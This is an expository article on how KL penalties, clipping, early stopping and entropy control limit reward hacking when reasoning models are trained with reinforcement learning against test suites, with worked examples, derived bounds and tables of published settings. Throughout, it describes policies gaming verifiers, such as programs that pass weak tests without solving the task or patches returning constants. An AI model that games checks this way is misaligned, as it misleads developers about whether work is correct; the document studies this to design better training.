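# KL penalties, early stopping and regularization as limits on reward exploitation in reasoning RL

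## How reasoning models are trained and where a limit can be placed

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In mathematics and programming, the score usually comes from an automated check, such as comparing the response with a known answer or running test cases. Training with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model being trained is the *policy*, a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The *verifier* is the program, test suite or judge model that accepts or rejects each response.

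Verifiers sometimes accept wrong work, and because training raises the probability of whatever passes, the policy can produce more of it over time. Developers have several ways to limit this. The best known comes from an earlier method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on human preferences supplies the score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for a limit in RLHF, which is that a policy maximizing only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Researchers disagree about how well the same limits work when a test suite supplies the score.

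### A coding task

Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers. The verifier runs three tests, on the lists [3, 1, 2], [10, 40, 30, 20] and [5, 9]. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of training in four steps. The policy writes several programs for the prompt, say eight. The verifier scores each one 1 or 0. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average, then adjusts the model's parameters to make programs with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential open reasoning model, describes the same loop at scale, with 16 responses per question, 32 questions per step and, for the variant R1-Zero, 10,400 steps.

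Suppose that three of the eight programs are correct, three fail the tests, and two sort the list and return the second item from the end. Those two pass because none of the three test lists contains a repeated number, but on [7, 7, 4] they return 7 when the right answer is 4. The *proxy reward*, which is the score that training maximizes, averages 5/8. The *true reward*, which is the score the developer cares about, averages 3/8. Each flawed program is a *hack*, meaning a response that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task. The *hack share* is the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks, here 2/5. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses essentially these definitions. They do not depend on intent, so an ordinary mistake that the verifier accepts counts as a hack just as much as a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers.

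Later in training, the same prompt might yield two correct programs, five flawed ones and one failure. The proxy reward has risen to 7/8, the true reward has fallen to 2/8, and the hack share is now 71 percent. This is *reward hacking*, in which training raises the proxy reward through hacks while the true reward stalls or falls. If *p* is the proportion of responses that pass and *q* is the hack share, the true reward is *p*(1 − *q*), which rises with *p* and falls with *q*. Moya and colleagues analyse an idealized version of training, with a fixed verifier and infinitely small steps. They show that the proxy reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch if and only if, at some moment, the increase in *q* lowers the true reward faster than the increase in *p* raises it.

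Real test suites have such gaps. *TestJack* (2026) describes a task from the Open Library code base that required a program to move readers' notes between records and count the conflicts. The official test contained one note and one conflict, so a patch that returned a constant passed without changing the tests or the test harness. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained models on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about 3 tests each; an extended version has about 105 per task. The figures are worse for harder problems. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) examined programs that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for difficult competition problems. Of the programs that passed, 17.83 percent were correct with the tests of one existing dataset and 55.88 percent with a stronger suite. In the terms above, the hack share was about 82 percent under the first suite and 44 percent under the second,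 before any training against either.

Zhang also points out that these errors do not average out over many attempts as random noise would, because a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. The sorting program passes as reliably as a correct one, and the comparison within the group does not push the policy away from it.

The hack share is harder to measure than to define because someone has to establish which accepted programs are wrong. A larger test suite helps but has its own faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded responses in one model family that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, and confirmed that the code was wrong in 47.57 percent of them. Tests can also reject correct work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found at least one such test in 55 percent of the tasks it judged in SWE-Gym, a training set for coding agents.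 Rejecting correct work wastes training signal but does not reward hacks.

### The GRPO objective

Many RLVR recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper variant of the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average score of the group instead. For each prompt and its group of *G* responses, it maximizes the expected value of

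$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta\,k_{i,t}\Big\}$$

The sums run over the responses *i* in the group and the tokens *t* (words or word fragments) in each response, and *L*ᵢ is the number of tokens in response *i*.

*A*ᵢ is the group-relative advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the first group of eight programs above, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each accepted program has an advantage of +0.77 and each rejected program has an advantage of −1.29. The two hacks receive the same advantage as the three correct programs.

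The probability ratio ρ is the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the responses. Raising ρ when the advantage is positive raises the objective, so training makes good responses more likely.

*Clipping* caps this gain. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) gives 0.2 as the usual choice of ε. With that setting, if a token started with a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 in an accepted response brings no further gain, nor does lowering it below 0.08 in a rejected response.

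The last term is the *KL penalty*. The coefficient β sets its strength, and *k* estimates how far the policy has moved from a *reference model*, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. The formula is *k* = *r* − log *r* − 1, where *r* is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. This estimate is zero when the two models assign the token the same probability and positive otherwise.

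### What KL divergence measures

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from the reference model is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible responses *y*. Take a prompt with only two: a genuine attempt, which fails because the problem is too hard, and a hack, which passes. The reference model gives the attempt a probability of 0.9 and the hack 0.1. If training moves the policy to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Had the reference model given the hack a probability of only 0.01, the same final policy would lie at a divergence of 1.61. The measure therefore charges most for responses that the reference model rarely gives.

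The size of the penalty depends on β. Suppose the objective is the reward minus β times the divergence. If β is 0.04, raising the hack's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.02 and gains 0.4 in proxy reward, so training makes the change. If β is 1, the penalty is 0.51, which exceeds the gain. But the penalty does not distinguish hacks from correct solutions, so a policy that learned a rare correct solution would be penalized at the same rate.

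### Four places for a limit

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from a reference model. A developer can also limit the size of each update, the number of updates, or how narrow the policy's distribution becomes.

Clipping limits the size of an update only loosely. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as removing the incentive to move the ratio outside the clipping range, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that it cannot strictly keep the ratio inside that range. Settings also vary widely. The first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* set ε to 10, which under the formula above allows an elevenfold rise in probability and does not limit decreases. In *DeepSeekMath*, the policy makes only one update on each batch of responses, so the ratio is 1 at that update and clipping has no effect.

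Clipping does not limit total drift, because it compares the policy only with the recent version that generated the current responses. Once the policy has moved, it generates new responses, and the next update starts from the new position. With ε at 0.2, a token that begins at a probability of 1 in 10,000 can grow by a factor of 1.2 in each round and reach 0.91 after fifty rounds, while staying within the permitted range in every round. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation* (2023) likewise concludes that a clipped policy in RLHF can still arrive at reward hacking after enough rounds, and gives this as its reason for adding a KL term against a fixed reference.

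The reference model need not stay fixed, however. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps, because the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps and they wanted to give it room to explore. With this kind of *reference reset*, the penalty limits only the drift since the last reset. A run of 10,400 steps uses 26 reference models in succession, with no cap on the distance between the first and the last.

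*Early stopping* limits the number of updates by ending training before the policy has fully optimized the proxy reward, or by picking a checkpoint from before that point. In a version of this, the second stage of *DeepSeek-R1* ran for 1,700 steps but used rewards from a learned preference model only in the last 400, because the developers found that more steps with that signal may lead to reward hacking.

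Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For a token it is −Σ π log π, summed over the possible tokens, which gives 0.69 for two equally likely options and 0.33 for a split of 0.9 and 0.1. *Entropy control* covers any term or rule that keeps entropy from falling too low or rising too high. Developers commonly track entropy during training, as in *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe. Entropy does not depend on which option is the likely one. A policy that gives a hack 0.9 and a correct program 0.1 has the same entropy as one that gives the hack 0.1 and the correct program 0.9, although the KL divergence between the two policies is 1.76.

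### Why published values of β are not comparable

PPO-style training usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. The penalty at each token is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's probability, and these penalties add up over the response. GRPO instead applies the penalty directly in the loss, the quantity that the optimizer minimizes, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In the version given above, the penalty is averaged over the tokens.

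The difference between summing and averaging the per-token divergence grows with response length. If a 1,000-token response departs from the reference model by 0.01 per token, the summed divergence is 10, and with β at 0.04 the penalty takes 0.4 off the reward for a pass. With averaging, the divergence is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.0004. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that summing may implicitly penalize long responses and so keep the policy from learning to reason at length. GRPO also divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation but does not rescale the penalty, so the same β has a different relative weight on easy and hard prompts.

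Placement also changes the direction in which the penalty pushes the model. Training estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses because computing it exactly over all possible responses is infeasible. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared two common estimates, placing each in the reward and in the loss. On average, the plain log-ratio gives the correct gradient of the KL divergence in the reward but a gradient of zero in the loss, so a recipe can list a positive β and exert no systematic pull towards the reference. GRPO's estimate in the loss does pull, but it follows the gradient of the divergence measured in the opposite direction at each token. When Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with β at 0.05, the log-ratio in the reward outperformed GRPO's version by a relative 6 percent on similar problems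 and 19 percent on college science questions. They treated the verifier as reliable, so these results concern capability rather than reward hacking.

*DeepSeekMath* reports a β of 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* reports 0.001. These values aren't directly comparable, because the second recipe also resets its reference model and defines its objective using the probabilities of whole responses. Some RLHF recipes adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024), so no single value describes the run. The divergence a policy reached is a better basis for comparison, provided the reference model and measurement method are the same.

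### The question in dispute

The central question is whether these limits do anything better than stop optimization early, which gives up capability for safety. Moya and colleagues prove that no rule relying only on the policy and the verifier's labels can guarantee, regardless of which accepted responses are wrong, that it will reduce hacks without losing correct responses. A limit can still be useful without that guarantee, for instance when the reference model already favours correct responses.

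Defenders of the KL penalty argue that staying close to the reference model is a real safeguard because that model seldom produces hacks. Many designers of RLVR recipes reply that a programmatic checker leaves much less to exploit than a learned reward model, and that the penalty mostly holds back learning. Sceptics regard all such limits as forms of early stopping, which reduce hacking only by reducing learning. Others blame the standard penalty and think that regularizers with a better choice of distance or reference can reduce hacking without the usual loss of capability.

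## The view that staying close to a reference model is a real safeguard

The oldest argument for the KL penalty is that it keeps the policy's responses similar to those a learned reward model was trained on. In RLHF, the reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses that the reference model has written. Those comparisons support its scores for similar responses, but it has to extrapolate when a response is unlike them. If the policy moves far from the reference model, it may produce responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

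A test suite isn't trained on samples, so its reliability isn't tied to the reference model in the same way. For RLVR, the argument depends instead on the premise that the reference model seldom produces hacks. If so, a policy that stays close enough to it cannot produce many either.

### Origins in melody generation and summarization

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes a reward but is penalized for departing from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that compose melodies. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note and kept a fixed copy of it as the reference. They then used reinforcement learning to reward melodies that followed rules of music theory, such as staying in key and avoiding long runs of one note. They warned that such hand-written rewards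 often cannot be fully trusted, so they wanted the network to keep most of what it had learned from real songs.

With the reference copy, the share of notes in excessively repeated passages fell from 63.3 percent to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies to the original network's. A network trained on the rules alone no longer followed the patterns in the songs. The reference copy gave that network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, no better than a random choice among the 38 available actions.

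The same work contains an early case of reward exploitation. In a second task, Jaques and colleagues found that the network, which wrote chemical formulas, could exploit the reward by writing a single nitrogen atom over and over or a long chain of carbon atoms. They fixed this by changing the reward. The final network, trained with the reference in place, still favoured simple molecules full of carbon, partly because the reference network also gave carbon a high probability. Its average drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

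Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward model trained on human comparisons. They argued that the penalty keeps the policy from "moving too far from the range where r is valid", with *r* being the reward model. When they removed the penalty and rewarded positive sentiment, as scored by a classifier, the model wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with a bonus for high entropy produced similar gibberish.

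With the penalty in force, the summarization models still copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news articles, and raters preferred the results to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The copied summaries were usually accurate, so it is debatable whether they count as hacks. The original model already copied some of the time, and a KL penalty does relatively little to discourage a model from doing more of what the reference model already does.

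The clearest early evidence that distance from the reference model matters comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. The penalty was meant to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model had seen in training. The researchers trained a series of policies against an early reward model with different values of β, then asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

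This supports the premise that a learned reward is more reliable near the reference, but leaves open whether a penalty is the best way to stay there. In a later experiment, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge model, with KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and scored the results with a stronger judge. The policies showed similar reward hacking at every weight, although a KL penalty has helped in other runs with judge models.

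### The optimum of the penalized objective

The penalty's effect has an exact description if training finds the best possible policy. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where *r*(*y*) is the reward for response *y*. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the reward over β:

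$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*. If we put this expression for the reward into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

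The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of this proof. Ziegler and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how much reward their policies could have earned at a given divergence. After two million training episodes, the policies were still well short of the optimum, though more training closed most of the gap.

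With a verifier that gives 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). For a prompt where, as before, the only alternatives are an honest attempt that fails and a hack that passes, the table gives the probability of the hack at the optimum.

| Probability of the hack in the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.23 | 0.9996 | above 0.9999 |
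| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.02 | above 0.9999 |

The second row shows why defenders care about what the reference model rarely does. At β = 0.1, a hack that starts at one in a million reaches only 2 percent, whereas one that starts at one in ten takes over almost completely. At β = 0.04, the penalty holds back neither. In practice, a rare hack may also go unreinforced for a long time because the policy has to sample it before training can reward it. The formula omits this delay because it describes only where training would end.

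### Reading the optimum as a Bayesian update

The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the results to sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the likelihood, and the optimal policy as the posterior.

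They introduce a yes-or-no event, which can stand for "this response is acceptable", and set its probability given a response to e^(r/β), where r is the reward. The reward must be zero or less for this to be a valid probability. Subtracting 1 from a verifier's scores of 0 and 1 meets that requirement without changing the optimum. A response that passes then has a likelihood of 1, and one that fails has a likelihood of e^(−1/β). The posterior is the distribution of the reference model's responses, conditional on the response being acceptable. A network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, so training looks for the closest one it can represent, which is called variational inference.

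On this reading, the penalty helps define the goal. Without it, the objective is only to maximize reward, so an ideal optimizer would give the highest-scoring response every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward were perfect. They cite reduced fluency and diversity in translation, summarization and code generation as signs of it.

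When a verifier accepts many responses and the objective has no KL penalty, a policy that always passes by hacking scores as well as one that always passes by solving the problem. Any positive β breaks the tie. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) prove in *Wrong the Same Way* that the exact optimum keeps the reference model's hack share on each prompt, though they also find that real training departs from this.

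In the Bayesian reading, β sets how strongly the policy updates on the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on language model safety, describes a range from treating an observation as absolute truth to updating only modestly under a strong penalty. At β = 0.02, a pass outweighs a fail by e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹ to one, which is more confidence than most test suites deserve. The same work adds that explicit penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping once the policy reaches a given divergence.

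The Bayesian reading of the KL penalty treats reward as evidence but provides no check on it. A hack that passes the grader gets the same reward as a correct solution, and so the same likelihood. Korbak and colleagues took the reward as given, though they acknowledged that policies can exploit errors in reward models and that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### A bound on the change in hack probability

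Moya and colleagues derive a guarantee from closeness to the reference model. As before, *p* is the pass rate, and *p*₀ is its value in the reference model. *K* is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, measured over whole responses and averaged over prompts. Training maximizes *p* − β*K*. They again idealize training as infinitely small steps along the true gradient (exact gradient flow), so this quantity never falls.

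If training starts at the reference model, *K* is zero and the quantity equals *p*₀. At every later moment, *p* − β*K* is therefore at least *p*₀. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, it follows that

$$K\le\frac{p-p_0}{\beta}\le\frac{1-p_0}{\beta}$$

The remaining step uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how far the probability of any event can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence. Applied to the event that a response is a hack, whose probability is *p*_H, it gives

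$$|p_H-p_{H,\mathrm{ref}}|\le\sqrt{K/2}$$

Suppose the reference model passes 30 percent of the time and β is 0.02. Then *K* may reach 0.7/0.02 = 35 nats, the unit of divergence with natural logarithms. The bound on the change in any probability is then the square root of 35/2, or about 4.2, which rules nothing out because no probability can change by more than 1. The bound is informative only when *K* is below 2, which here requires β above 0.35. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 requires *K* of at most 0.02, and so a β of about 35. If every prompt starts at a pass rate of 30 percent, the policy would learn almost nothing under so strong a penalty, since the optimum formula gives a final pass rate of only 30.6 percent.

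The weakness comes partly from the proof. Under the same assumptions, the exact optimum at β = 0.02 has a divergence of about 1.2 nats, far below the permitted 35, because moving all the probability onto accepted responses requires a divergence of only log(1/0.3). Pinsker's inequality also doesn't account for how rare the event was initially, and the defenders' argument relies on that rarity.

A sharper calculation uses the fact that sorting responses into hacks and everything else can only reduce the divergence. If the hack probability rises from *h*₀ to *h*, then *K* must be at least

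$$h\log\frac{h}{h_0}+(1-h)\log\frac{1-h}{1-h_0}$$

Raising the hack probability from one in a million to 0.1 takes at least 1.06 nats. With *p*₀ at 0.3, a β of 0.67 keeps *K* below that, so the hack probability cannot reach 0.1. Under the optimum formula, the pass rate can still climb from 30 to about 66 percent, so the penalty is a real safeguard that leaves room to learn. If the reference model hacks once in a hundred responses, keeping the hack probability below 0.1 requires a β of about 4.9, and the pass rate can rise only to about 34 percent.

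The strength of the guarantee therefore depends heavily on the reference model. Moya and colleagues likewise note, in general terms, that the bound implies few hacks only when the reference model produces few and the permitted divergence is small. The bound limits the size of the change but not its direction, so their proof that no such rule can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses still applies to the penalty.

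The bound also uses the divergence over the whole response, while GRPO averages the penalty over tokens. With that averaging, a β of 0.04 on a 1,000-token response acts roughly like 0.00004, and the limit on *K* becomes 17,500 nats. The bound assumes exact gradient flow, but real training estimates gradients from samples and takes finite steps, either of which can lower the penalized objective. Each reference reset restarts the bound from a new reference.

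### Legible text and stable training

Defenders also value the penalty for keeping text readable and training stable. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), errors in the reward model make the algorithm's estimates of future reward, and therefore its updates, inaccurate. The policy may then exploit the errors and produce nonsense. The initial model already writes well, so keeping the policy close to it counteracts this drift.

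In an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, the KL penalty kept a model's text coherent while the model optimized for the opposite of what the researchers wanted. A coding error had reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, which preserved the pull towards natural language. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only that, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished.

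In RLVR, readability needs separate protection because a verifier that checks only an answer or a test result does not reward it. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a natural baseline that first trains the model to imitate human demonstrations, then applies RLVR with a KL penalty towards the resulting model. This is meant to improve correctness while keeping the structure of human work. The paper compares the baseline with its own method, VARL, which adds a discriminator, a second model that gives feedback on the outputs. On a coding task based on the number puzzle Countdown, hacking stayed above 96 percent in every version of the baseline, while VARL reduced it to 1 percent.

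*Right in the Right Way* attributes the failure to the penalty acting on individual tokens, while human-like structure is a property of a whole response. A hacked program can stay close to the imitation-trained model in KL divergence by reusing many of its tokens and local patterns.

Some arithmetic supports this explanation. If the imitation-trained model hacked in 1 percent of its responses, raising that to 96 percent would require only about 4.3 nats of KL divergence, whatever the length of the program. In a 400-token program, that averages about 0.01 nats per token. A harmless change of style that shifted each token's distribution by 0.05 nats would add 20 nats in total. A penalty strong enough to prevent the hack would therefore suppress the change of style first.

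## The view that programmatic checkers make the penalty unnecessary

Many RLVR recipes remove the KL penalty by setting its coefficient β to zero. Their designers mostly accept the argument for the penalty in RLHF, which is that it keeps the policy close to responses the reward model can score reliably. But they hold that this reason no longer applies when a fixed rule supplies the score, and that the penalty then only adds computation and slows learning.

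### The stated reasons

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO, gives the fullest version of the argument. A rule that compares a final answer with a known one has no training data for the policy to drift away from, and the paper describes rule-based verifiers as "eliminating the concerns of distributional shift". It adds that dropping the KL penalty saves memory and computation, and it cites Open-Reasoner-Zero, another open recipe, for the claim that doing so may also improve performance.

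Zhao, Chen and colleagues made the same argument a year later in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026). They trained models to reach correct answers with less text. They argue that worries about an unreliable reward "do not arise" because a program can check both correctness and length, and add that the KL penalty may "overly constrain policy updates".

*DAPO* makes a different argument against the KL penalty. RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far, but a policy that learns long reasoning can diverge significantly from the initial model, so the paper concludes that "this restriction is not necessary".

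A policy may move further from the reference model during training than its improvement requires. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the R1-Zero variant improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. For a single prompt whose pass rate rises by that much, the smallest possible KL divergence is about 0.96 nats, regardless of response length. To reach this minimum, the policy would have to give the reference model's correct responses more often and change nothing else. Training also changes length and style, which adds divergence, and R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer.

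Some of that extra movement may not be needed for accuracy. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that R1-Zero's base model already wrote self-correcting phrases such as "wait" on mathematics problems. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

Removing the penalty also saves memory and computation. *Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025), a report on a 32-billion-parameter medical model, explains that PPO-based RLHF keeps four large models in memory, namely the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value network that predicts reward. GRPO removes the value network, and a programmatic checker replaces the reward model. Setting the penalty coefficient β to zero removes the reference model and leaves only the policy. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter model occupies 64 gigabytes,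 and it also has to process every response to supply the probabilities for the penalty. Zhao and colleagues report that their method halves memory use, but it also simplifies the reward and the advantage calculation, so the saving does not come from removing the reference model alone.

Adly and colleagues also observe that the policy "diverges substantially during training regardless of the KL penalty". This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the penalty constrains the policy too much, because a penalty too weak to affect how the policy changes cannot hold back much learning. Both claims can be true only if they refer to penalties of different strengths, and few of these papers specify the strength.

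### Published settings

Later work often adopts β = 0 as part of an existing recipe. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO's objective as its default. Two other papers from 2026 varied β before settling on zero. *iGRPO*, by Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues, lets the model see its own best draft before it writes the response used for training. *AGPO*, by Xu, Yao and colleagues, changes GRPO's advantages so that training relies more on discouraging wrong responses than on reinforcing correct ones.

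Some developers keep a weak KL penalty and reset the reference model. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on training a small model for an unusually long time, responds directly to those who drop the penalty.

| Recipe | Date | β | Reference resets | Stated reason for the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek) | 2025 | 0.001 | Every 400 steps | Resets give the policy room to explore |
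| *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA) | July 2025 | 0.0001 | When validation scores fall or level off | Stable training and sustained entropy |
| *DAPO* (ByteDance, Tsinghua University) | March 2025 | 0 | None | Long reasoning moves the policy far from its start |
| *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* | March 2025 | 0 | None | Rule-based verifiers remove the problem of distributional shift; lower cost |
| Adly and colleagues (TachyHealth) | June 2025 | 0 | None | The policy diverges anyway; lower cost |
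| *UloRL* | July 2025 | 0 | None | Follows DAPO |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues (led from NVIDIA) | February 2026 | 0 | None | Little difference in scores; simpler training |
| Zhao and colleagues (Eastern Institute of Technology, Ningbo, and others) | February 2026 | 0 | None | Correctness and length are verifiable |
| Xu and colleagues (Nanjing University, Peking University, JD.com) | May 2026 | 0 | None | Best scores in their own comparison |
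| *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* | May 2026 | 0 | None | Uses DAPO's objective |

Closed laboratories mostly do not disclose this setting. *DAPO* stated in March 2025 that OpenAI's blog post on its reasoning model o1 concealed key technical details. The published recipes also come largely from experiments on models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the popularity of β = 0 in those recipes is weak evidence of how the largest commercial models are trained.

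Recipes that keep the penalty differ less from those that drop it than they appear to. Under the bound in the previous section, a β of 0.001 lets a policy that passes 30 percent of the time move up to 700 nats from its reference, and DeepSeek's resets allowed that distance again throughout the run. R1-Zero made its large gain on AIME under these conditions, which is evidence against the idea that any penalty at all prevents a model from learning to reason at length.

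### What removing the penalty gains

The papers behind the best-known recipes do not measure the effect of removing the KL penalty. *DAPO* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30 to 50 percent as the developers added five changes to plain GRPO, including a different treatment of overlong responses and the removal of prompts on which every response gets the same score. Dropping the KL penalty is not one of the five. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* sets the KL coefficient β to zero throughout. Adly and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that KL constraints are not essential for stable training. Both show that training can succeed without the penalty, but neither compares the same run with and without it.

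Hatamizadeh and colleagues did make the comparison. They trained with four values of β and obtained these results.

| Value of β | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, percent | 69.87 | 70.23 | 69.31 | 69.91 |

The best score came with a small penalty, but the scores differed by less than one point and did not rise or fall steadily with β. The largest penalty did slightly better than none. For comparison, increasing the number of responses per prompt from four to eight raised the score by about two points. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose β = 0 because it simplified training without a significant loss in performance, which is a weaker claim than saying the penalty is harmful. They trained for a single pass through the data.

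Xu and colleagues found a more regular pattern with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, alongside their results for ordinary GRPO with a β of 0.005.

| Benchmark | AGPO, β = 0 | AGPO, β = 0.0005 | AGPO, β = 0.001 | GRPO, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.2 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| Olympiad | 38.6 | 38.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |
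| AIME 2024 | 30.1 | 29.2 | 28.5 | 28.4 |

Scores fall as β rises on all three benchmarks and on the two others that Xu and colleagues tested. These five results are weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be, because they come from the same trained models, and a model that happened to train well would tend to score higher on every benchmark. The published scores also have no error bars.

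Judging by the last two columns, the penalty may matter more than the paper's main comparison implies. AGPO's lead over GRPO in single attempts almost disappears when AGPO uses a β of 0.001. Since the paper has no GRPO run without a penalty, some of AGPO's improvement may come from setting β to zero. With 256 attempts per problem, AGPO stays ahead even with the penalty, scoring 96.3 percent on MATH against GRPO's 94.7.

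Xu and colleagues caution that AGPO depends less on the penalty than GRPO and PPO do, because it relies mainly on discouraging wrong responses. A result for AGPO therefore may not carry over to these more common algorithms.

The penalties in both sets of experiments are very weak. Because GRPO averages over tokens, even the largest β tested, 0.01, is roughly equivalent to a coefficient of 0.00001 on the total divergence of a 1,000-token response. The previous section's example needed 0.67 to keep a very rare hack in check. The ablations therefore show that the usual penalties lower scores on mathematics benchmarks by at most a point or two, but not how much a penalty strong enough to guarantee protection would reduce capability.

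### Why prolonged training brought the penalty back

NVIDIA's developers restored a small KL penalty so that the model would keep improving for much longer than usual. In *Scaling Up RL*, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, using about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight successive runs. They mainly worried that the policy would settle early on a narrow set of responses. If all the responses in a GRPO group are nearly the same, they receive the same score, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

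They had already adopted several of DAPO's measures against this loss of entropy, including a higher upper clipping limit, and had raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. They report that a higher temperature only delayed the loss, and that a KL penalty was a stronger and more stable remedy. The penalty pulls the policy back towards a reference model that still spreads its probability over several options.

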